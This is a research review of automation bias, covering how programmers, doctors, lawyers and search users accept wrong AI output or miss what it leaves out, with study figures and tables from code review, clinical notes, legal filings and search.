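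Kaufman and Murali tested programmers' ability to judge code separately from writing it. They showed 86 programmers AI-written assertions, which are short checks that a program's result meets a stated condition. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the valid assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, and were about equally confident about both.

These rates give a low discrimination score (d′) of about 0.6. Someone with the same score but no bias toward either answer would have been right about 62% of the time on both correct and faulty assertions. The programmers' poor result on faulty assertions therefore reflects both difficulty telling the two kinds apart and a tendency to answer "correct". These results can't show whether the programmers would have been less inclined to answer "correct" if a person had written the assertions.

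In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied single-line suggestions. Fifty-five students wrote a Java program with an assistant designed to occasionally suggest a wrong line, such as one that counted down where the program should count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73). Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every wrong one. Students who accepted more wrong lines did only slightly worse on the finished program, perhaps because they corrected some of those lines later.

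Professionals, too, often accept suggestions provisionally. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers eventually kept only 52% of AI suggestions. Counting errors when suggestions are accepted can therefore overstate how many reach the finished program.

Programmers do not always favour AI. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. When participants learned that an AI had written the fix they preferred, they tended to switch to the human-written one, whatever its technical merit. Unlike these participants, programmers using an AI assistant usually have no human-written alternative to choose.

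### When an AI review leaves a problem out

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI review draws attention away from the problems it does not mention. They planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 people, nearly all working developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience. For each review, participants started from scratch, from a review by ChatGPT, or from a complete list of the planted problems that they believed was AI-generated.

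| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review they received | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in their final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's review identified 42% of the planted problems, yet the developers who received it reported no more of them than developers who worked without AI. Developers without AI found half of the planted problems. If those with ChatGPT's review had kept all the problems it identified and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. They did still look for other problems, and their final reviews contained nearly five issues that ChatGPT had not raised, but most of these were not planted problems, and their comments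 clustered around the lines that ChatGPT had named. The pattern resembles satisfaction of search in radiology.

ChatGPT missed problems, including a function for hexadecimal numbers that counted in base 8 instead of base 16. The additional issues it raised tended to be minor, such as missing comments in code that was already clear. Developers kept 89% of its points on average and saved no time.

The gap between 50% and 71% probably overstates the omission effect, because the problems that ChatGPT missed may have been harder than average for people to find too. Most of the planted problems also concerned the code's structure or documentation rather than its behavior. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes starting from an AI review as counterproductive, but the two groups found the same share of planted problems, so on that measure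 the AI review neither helped nor hurt.

Programmers who rely on newer AI reviewers can still make omission errors, because these reviewers miss many concerns that people raise. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. About 25% of the human reviewers' comments pointed out something missing, compared with 5% of the AI reviewers' comments. In a separate test, three current AI reviewers raised between 1% and 4% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. This is a strict standard, since two people reviewing the same file would not raise all the same concerns either. The results may also differ for ordinary code.

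An AI reviewer can also approve code that its own comments show to be faulty. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model, at one setting, accepted 28 wrong code changes and identified the defect in 16 of those reviews. A programmer who read only the verdict and merged one of those 16 changes would make a commission error despite contrary evidence later in the same review.

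### What tests and compilers catch

Unlike pilots and radiologists, programmers can check an assistant's output by running it. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test compares the program's result with the expected one. Both are good at catching obvious mistakes. One participant in Perry's study received code with a missing import, saw the error message and fixed it. The participant then wrote tests, and the code passed them, but the submitted solution was still insecure.

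Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. The database function above passes any test that uses ordinary names, and the refund function passes any test without refunds. In Sandoval's study, one accepted suggestion passed the basic tests even though a long product name could overwrite neighbouring memory. The maximum length was defined near the top of the same file.

A passed test can then lead programmers to stop looking for errors. One of Dissanayake's participants said of the tests and checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". AI-written tests do not remove the problem, since they contain assertions, the kind of check that was faulty in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

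Static analysis software can search for security flaws automatically, but Sandoval and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws for their study. They searched manually instead, which took about 66 person-hours. Liu and Gao found that the output of such software can also mislead AI agents.

Some rules a program must follow appear nowhere in its code or tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function that calculated an interest rate by a method that was plausible but wrong for its field. In all five attempts, an AI reviewer raised some other concern instead of questioning the method, and it declared the function correct. The test covered only five functions, but it illustrates why a programmer may need to know the business as well as the code.

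### How much AI-written code do people review?

Developers usually submit changes to a shared project as a pull request, which others can review before merging it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found that about 61% had no recorded review. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent wrote almost two thirds of the requests in this collection, so the figure depends heavily on how people use one product.

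In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones, so the 61% does not show that people neglect AI-written code in particular. The published counts also imply that at least one person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones.

The kind of involvement differed more. About a third of the human comments on agents' requests were commands to an AI agent or another automatic system, compared with 6% of those on humans' requests. The remaining comments include brief approvals and thanks as well as real criticism. But a developer may have read an agent's code carefully before submitting it, which the review would not show. The counts also include requests that nobody merged.

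Evidence from companies suggests that programmers review code more when AI is involved. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Either reviewers are more careful with AI-written code or it contains more that needs fixing. Neither result shows how many flaws got through.

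Programmers' own accounts suggest that some do. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed just over 100 people. Only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, and 99% said they had at least once accepted code that later revealed a subtle bug. The 99% figure means little alone, because nearly every programmer could say the same of a colleague's code. More informatively, respondents who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53), although both answers rely on memory, and people can only report the bugs they eventually found.

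## Do people accept wrong statements in AI-written text?

Programmers can test an assistant's code by running it, but doctors and lawyers can't test a drafted letter or brief that way. Sending a draft that contains a false statement may be a commission error, depending on what other information the sender had.

An alarm signals one problem, which a pilot can often check against gauges on the same panel. A page of AI-written text may contain dozens of claims, with nothing beside them to show which are false. The reader has to decide which claims to check and look them up elsewhere, such as in a patient's record, a guideline or a legal database. The wording does little to help the reader choose, because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones.

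*Black Box Warning* includes a 2023 example in which GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for treating meningitis in a patient with HIV. The plan was detailed and well organised, but two of its recommendations could have seriously harmed the patient. When a clinician asked GPT-4 to assess the plan, it called it "comprehensive and well-informed". Asked for references on one of the two recommendations, GPT-4 cited World Health Organization guidelines that strongly recommend against it. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a second opinion from a similar model is still not independent evidence.

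Fluent text probably makes people check less. Sánchez calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Such a test would give people the same false claims in confident and in clumsy wording.

### When is it a commission error?

How easily a reader can find evidence against a statement in AI-written text varies. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case from such text makes a commission error, because a short search could have shown that the case doesn't exist. A patient who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot and has no other source is misinformed but hasn't made a commission error.

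Many cases fall between commission errors and plain misinformation. A doctor who reads an outdated vaccination recommendation could find the current guidance in a few clicks, but nothing on the screen suggests a need to look. A workable test is whether the person could have found the mistake by checking, given the time and sources they had. By this test, the same sentence can be a commission error for the doctor who approves it and plain misinformation for the patient who receives it.

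### Wrong numbers beside the right ones

The definition is easiest to apply when the correct answer is on the screen. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report, the rules for reading it, and a one-sentence statement of the AI's figure. The researchers had written the statements. Each person saw ten tables, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which were shown with a statement that gave the wrong figure.

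| Mistake in the AI's figure | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% | 18% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% | about 23% |
| Number that broke one of the rules | 31% | 69% |

People accepted about a third of the four wrong figures overall, if one was mistyped, one came from the wrong year, one came from the wrong category and one broke a rule.

The high rate in the last row is probably due more to difficulty than to trust in the AI. On another table, where the AI's figure was right but people needed specialist knowledge to see why, 79% of them wrongly rejected it. People who deferred to the AI would have accepted it. The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the AI's figures caused.

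Beck and colleagues also showed some people three correct figures at the start and others three wrong ones, but this made no difference to how people judged the rest. That is surprising, because the mammography and life-support experiments began with correct advice to build trust. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants in the Beck study had no clear effect either.

When people had to type in the correct number after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who did not have to type anything. The paper's abstract presents the drop in rejections as a harm because people accepted more wrong figures.

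Attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. Just under half of the participants had answered a survey about them at least a week earlier, and those with a more favourable view accepted more of the wrong figures. This is a correlation, but the delay makes it unlikely that the task shaped their survey answers.

### Draft replies to patients

Many American health systems now offer doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 such drafts in a simulation, four of which contained a serious planted mistake. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the mistakes: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

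In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-written drafts of messages, four of which contained mistakes. On average, the doctors let through two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 (65%) missed each mistake, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least one doctor in five must therefore have edited each faulty draft and still left the mistake in, so an edit doesn't prove that somebody checked the message's content.

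The two emergencies fit the definition of a commission error most clearly, because the warning signs were in the patients' own messages, although those drafts were also wrong in what they left out. Only five doctors caught the diabetic emergency. More would probably have recognised it without a draft, but no group read the messages without one, so the experiment has no measure of how much the drafts raised the error rate.

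Doctors at work seem to treat drafts more sceptically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in real pilot projects, doctors used few drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used. They could ignore a draft and write their own reply, whereas the task in the simulation was to review and edit the drafts.

Researchers at Dartmouth College analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and compared AI drafts with real replies. They concluded that doctors may need longer to correct a draft than to write a message themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A doctor in a hurry then has a reason to leave a doubtful sentence uncorrected.

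The simulation also had an unusually high error rate, with mistakes in 22% of the drafts. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of AI advice in African primary care, found fabricated or inaccurate information in 3.4% of 1,469 responses. If doctors let through two thirds of those faulty responses, about 23 in every 1,000 responses overall would pass with a false statement. The true figure could be higher, because people who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them. It could also be lower, if real mistakes are easier to spot than the four in the simulation.

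Reviewers can do much better than the doctors in the simulation. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that the reviewer of a dictated note can compare it with a recording or a fresh memory of what the doctor said, while a drafted reply has no original to compare it with.

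### Wrong diagnostic advice

The doctors in Biro's study had to work with the drafts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what happens when doctors can choose whether to look at the AI's advice. In this randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult the usual medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

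NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Doctors with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

This average includes the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the errors did not affect results in those cases, the gap in the other three would double to about 37 points. That is still not an excess error rate because nobody worked without advice, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

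The doctors had references at hand, so following the wrong advice counts as a commission error if they could have used those references to detect the mistake in the time available. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course evidently did not fully protect them from following wrong advice, but every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

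### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Showing sources next to an AI-written answer may make it easier to check, because readers don't have to look elsewhere. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system called CORA that does this. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their own answer.

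The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Whether they changed their minds was closely related to what they thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
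| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Overall, the doctors gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted (35%). The published counts also give a rough baseline for how often doctors abandon right answers unprompted. When CORA agreed with a doctor's right answer, the doctor changed it to a wrong one in only six of 473 cases (1.3%). Agreement probably discourages second thoughts, so this estimate is low, but there is little doubt that CORA's wrong answers caused most of the 17 errors.

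It is less certain that the citations were to blame. Chanda and colleagues did not vary them at random, and doctors rated them only after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors already half convinced by the answer may have been more inclined to see support in the passages. The percentages are also imprecise because the two cells contained only 23 and 25 cases.

Even so, these doctors had looked at the evidence before they abandoned a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. This resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" of the students in the life-support simulation, but the students' readings contradicted the aid, whereas a passage on the right topic may appear to confirm the aid's answer.

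These are commission errors in a somewhat weaker sense than those in the emissions task. The doctors had agreed not to consult other sources, so their only contrary evidence was their own knowledge and the mismatch between each passage and CORA's claim. Some of their right answers were presumably guesses, which it isn't unreasonable to change.

Answering before they saw the AI's answer may have protected them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Explanations written by a language model had a particularly strong effect on doctors when shown first. People who ask a chatbot a question usually see its answer before forming their own.

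CORA was wrong in about one answer in eight, and none of these mistakes were planted. The study ran it on Llama 4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. In a separate test without doctors, the same system was wrong about half as often when it used the stronger GPT-5. A better model gives users fewer mistakes to catch, but the study did not test whether they would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

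### Invented cases in court

Court filings show that people also accept false AI-written statements outside experiments. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Made-up cases can look convincing. In an appeal over a Social Security claim in Arizona, three non-existent cases each had a case number and the initials of a real judge. The court found that 12 of the 19 cases in the brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", according to Cronkite News (2025).

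Lawyers also misread and misquote cases without AI, but hardly anyone invents a whole case by accident. The unaided rate of invented cases must be close to zero, so nearly all of these commission errors are probably excess errors.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, it listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The few others included experts, prosecutors and judges.

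In a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false information in 17% to 33% of their answers. Such tools also appear in Charlotin's database, although the tool is unidentified in most of the American lawyers' entries.

The database proves that the error happens in many courts, but it cannot provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The count of errors is also incomplete. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he tracks only decisions in which a court discusses the use of AI in more than passing and, with a few exceptions, finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. The database therefore misses any invented case that no judge or opponent looks up.

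For the same reason, growth in the count does not show that people have become more careless. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, so the total tripled in less than ten months. But AI use also increased. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If twice as many filings involved AI and people checked them as carefully as before, the number of invented citations would double. Courts may also have become more alert to them.

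The record also leaves out most of the subtler false statements, such as when a brief cites a real case for a claim the case does not support, because someone has to read the case to notice the error. Lawyers who check only that each case exists could still file false statements about the law without appearing in most of these statistics.

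## Do people notice what an AI answer leaves out?

An AI answer with no false statements can still mislead by leaving something out. A reader who relies on the answer and doesn't notice the gap makes an omission error.

### Missing branches in a diagram

In 1978, long before chatbots, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a list of possible problems. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design and results.

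The full diagram had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

| Share of failures attributed to | Full diagram (93 students) | First shortened diagram (29) | Second shortened diagram (26) |
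|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "Other" if students had fully allowed for the removed branches | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the branches missing from the first shortened diagram assigned them 39 percentage points. When those branches were left out, "other" rose by only about six points, and the rest went to the causes still shown. With the second shortened diagram, "other" gained 15 of the 53 points assigned to the missing branches. In a further study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures less likely overall.

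Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did the same task. Those who saw the first shortened diagram attributed 21.5% of failures to "other", but based on the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram, the figure should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. But the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students, so their knowledge may have helped. The two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so this difference is uncertain.

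Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations: availability (the missing causes may not come to mind), ambiguity (people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to) and credibility (people may trust the diagram to include the important causes). Such trust is reasonable, since people who draw diagrams usually do include them. In the experiment, students only had to say how much was missing. They might have done better if asked to name other reasons a car won't start.

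### How an incomplete answer differs from a silent alarm

When an alarm fails to sound, a pilot still has gauges as reminders of what to check. An incomplete AI answer, by contrast, looks finished and comes with no list of what it should have contained. *OmitEHR* (2026), which presents a program for finding gaps in AI summaries of patient records, argues that this makes omissions harder to detect than invented statements.

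An incomplete answer also contains plenty to check, so even a careful reader may not look for what it leaves out. A doctor can correct a date, improve a sentence and check every dose in a drafted summary without ever asking whether a diagnosis is missing.

To check whether the draft is complete, the doctor would first have to work out what belongs in it, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save. The program in *OmitEHR* works in the same order, first identifying the important information in the patient's record and then checking whether the summary covers it.

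Deciding what counts as an omission takes judgement, because a summary is meant to leave things out. A missing detail matters only if the reader needed it, and two doctors may disagree about that.

### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists have studied a related problem, satisfaction of search, for decades. Readers who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. This effect is well established, but researchers disagree about whether it occurs because readers stop searching early.

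*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, radiologists examined chest X-rays that each contained a real abnormality. The researchers added a conspicuous artificial nodule to half of the images. Radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the nodule was present, although they spent about as long on those images as on the others. An eye-tracking study by the same group found that radiologists looked at the real abnormality for about as long with the nodule as without it.

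Equal total time doesn't rule out a shorter search, because examining the nodule takes time too. In a later study of CT scans, which show the body in slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, so their total time was again about the same. Most of these readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might behave differently.

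A reader who keeps searching the image may still miss a second abnormality. Finding the first may lead the reader to look for more of the same kind, or thinking about it may use up attention needed for the rest of the image.

Hollingworth and colleagues tested early stopping with a simpler task. Sixty people without medical training and a smaller group of radiologists searched forest scenes for transparent faces. Some scenes contained a conspicuous face, some a faint one, and some both. Participants had about 30 seconds per scene on average.

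Both groups missed more of the faint faces when a conspicuous one was also present. The effect was larger in people who stopped sooner after finding the conspicuous face. This supports the idea that stopping early is a cause, at least under time pressure. But the researchers did not control when people stopped, so less attentive people might have both stopped sooner and missed more for some other reason.

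### Do software marks have the same effect?

A mark from detection software might lead a reader to stop searching, as the reader's own finding can. The 2004 mammography experiment gives no clear sign of this. With software, recalls for cancers fell less in cases where all the prompts were in the wrong place than in cases with no prompts. One might expect the opposite if wrong prompts had ended the search. But readers got credit for a cancer even if they recalled the woman because of a wrong prompt, which could have hidden the effect.

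Some studies cannot show whether people notice what an AI leaves out. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI*, readers could only confirm or reject the software's marks, so the evaluation excluded the six lesions that the software had missed. These lesions would have made a weak test anyway. When working alone, all the readers had missed the same four, and each of the other two had been found by only one reader.

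*Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* reports that the software missed 13 of 65 lesions on chest X-rays, including 10 of the 20 hardest to see. At least one reader found 12 of those 13. People can therefore find some of what software leaves out, but this count doesn't show whether the software's marks elsewhere made them less likely to do so.

A written report might also discourage further searching. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, discuss "satisfaction of report", in which a radiologist accepts an earlier report without reassessing the images. They class AI's influence on this bias as theoretical, but its influence on automation bias as supported by evidence. The closest evidence from written reviews comes from code review, where developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented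 on the lines it had named.

### What AI-written medical notes leave out

Researchers can count the missing and invented content in a medical note by comparing the note with its source. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 AI-written notes against transcripts of 25 consultations. The notes came from 18 versions of the software's instructions and workflow. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

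The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented and that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. These percentages understate the gap between the two problems, because the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes. The average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 inventions, a ratio of about nine to one.

The doctors judged that 44% of the invented sentences were serious, meaning they could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were more common overall, so there were more serious omissions (286) than serious inventions (84).

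Better instructions to the model reduced serious inventions from four to one and serious omissions from 24 to ten, with 25 notes for each version. Another version, which had the model extract facts before writing, produced 25 serious inventions and 47 serious omissions. So a more complete note does not necessarily contain more inventions. Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI, a London company, and developed the checking system themselves.

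Doctors in two American hospital systems assessed AI drafts during their ordinary work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of visit notes at the University of California, Davis. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot with 11 physicians. *OmitEHR* also cites studies of chart summaries by Kahl and colleagues and of emergency summaries by Williams and colleagues. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises another study by Song and colleagues.

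| Study | Text assessed | Left out | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 consultation notes | 1,712 sentences | 191 sentences |
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries | 46 omissions | 5 inventions |
| Song and colleagues | 50 clinical notes | 6 omissions | 1 invention |
| Stanford | 100 discharge summaries | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries |
| Davis pilot | 356 visit notes | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
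| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency summaries | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |

Omissions were more common in all six studies, but the margins varied widely. The rows are not directly comparable, since some count individual errors and others count documents with at least one error. The studies also tested different models, with Williams and colleagues using GPT-4 and the Stanford pilot using the much newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

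In the Davis pilot, inventions outnumbered omissions nine to seven among the errors that doctors gave one of the two highest ratings for potential harm. In the Stanford pilot, the only summary that a doctor rated as likely to cause moderate harm contained an omission. It mentioned that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the patient had completed the original treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

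AI may make fewer omissions when a task has a fixed list of required details. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested software that recorded simulated medication histories from video. Of 2,160 items, such as a drug's name or strength, the software got 36 wrong and left out 10. The paper calls these "commission" and "omission" errors, but they are errors in the software's record, not in a person's response to it.

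### Would a doctor have included it?

Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average, about as many omissions as in the AI notes they studied. An omission in an AI draft therefore doesn't prove that the software made the final note worse.

Comparisons of AI and human summaries have had mixed results. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs from a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who didn't know the author of each summary rated the AI versions as less complete (a median of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the physicians' versions) but about as correct. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays and changed less of the AI text than of the text by other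 physicians. The study concluded that, after editing, the AI versions were at least as complete but contained more made-up information.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI summary higher than the human one in 25 of 70 cases. One strength of those AI summaries was that they did not omit important information. A doctor in the Stanford pilot said that an AI summary had drawn attention to a patient's anaemia, which mattered to the patient's regular doctors but wasn't central to the hospital stay.

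The Davis survey came closest to measuring any omissions the software added. It asked doctors whether the draft left out anything they would have included had they written the note without AI. Their answers don't give an excess error rate, because doctors can't be sure what they would have written and could report only the gaps they noticed. If the draft also made them forget something, the survey would have missed it.

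Software logs can't fill this gap, because an unedited note may have been good enough as it was. In the same pilot, doctors left about 15% of 960 notes completely unedited, but 68% of the notes in the survey had no reported problem.

### Do reviewers catch fewer omissions than false statements?

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, although omissions seem easier to miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* interprets this to mean that people do miss omissions, but no more often than they miss false statements.

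That null result is weak evidence that the two kinds of error are equally easy to catch, because the doctors missed most errors of either kind and saw only four faulty drafts. The task may also have made omissions easier to detect than usual. A patient's message is short, so a doctor can reread it and see that the reply ignores a symptom, but the record of a long hospital stay is much harder to reread. A fairer test would misstate a fact in one summary and omit the same fact from another.

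AI reviewers catch wrong answers much more often than they notice missing ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked language models to correct lists of acceptable answers to 240 questions. The researchers had added wrong answers to the lists and removed right ones. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong answers but restored only 10–15% of the missing right ones.

The largest model did somewhat better on missing answers, but only because it proposed many additions, some of them unsupported. Giving the reviewer all the candidate answers and using a stronger model changed the size of the gap but not its direction. A model's approval of a summary may therefore be good evidence that the summary's statements are true, but much weaker evidence that the summary is complete.

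### Do people open the sources?

People can discover what an answer left out by reading something else. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports how often people do this after a Google search, based on browsing records from 900 American adults for March 2025. Of 68,879 searches, 18% produced an AI summary above the ordinary results.

| What people did on the results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
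|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Even with both kinds of click combined, people opened a link on about 9% of pages with a summary, compared with 15% of pages without one. Since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, a lack of sources doesn't explain the low rate. Pew recorded only the first three source links in each summary, so the 1% could be slightly too low.

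The summaries did not necessarily cause the difference, because Google showed them more often for some kinds of search than for others. One appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants to visit its website, while someone who asks for a boiling point may need only a number. Pew Research Center also repeated the March searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may originally have seen a different page.

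People may also have clicked less because the answer was sufficient. The typical summary was 67 words long and must have left out most of what its sources contained, but many people would not have needed the rest. Some may already have known enough to judge the answer without opening a source.

To measure omission errors, researchers would have to randomly show people either an AI summary or ordinary search results for the same question, include some summaries with a known gap, and check what people concluded. Browsing records don't show what people concluded, so they would show only an ended session whether someone left with a complete answer or missed an important warning.

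## Which remedies reduce which error?

Moving an aid's alarm threshold mostly exchanges one error for the other. Other remedies are meant to change how people use the aid, through training, warnings, explanations or the order in which people see the evidence. In many experiments, researchers tested these remedies only on commission errors. When they tested both errors, they often found an effect on just one.

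### A second person, an instruction and a prompt

Skitka's follow-up with 144 students tested several remedies for both errors. In the same flying task, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair steered and pressed the buttons, while the other had 75 multiplication problems to solve, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for watching the gauges and the map.

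Students in one group were told they could check the aid's directives, and those in a second group were told they had to. Students in the third group were also told they had to check, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
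| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about both errors | 2.59 |

Neither working in pairs nor the "Verify" prompt had a significant effect on either error. Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew the same conclusions in the published version of the study.

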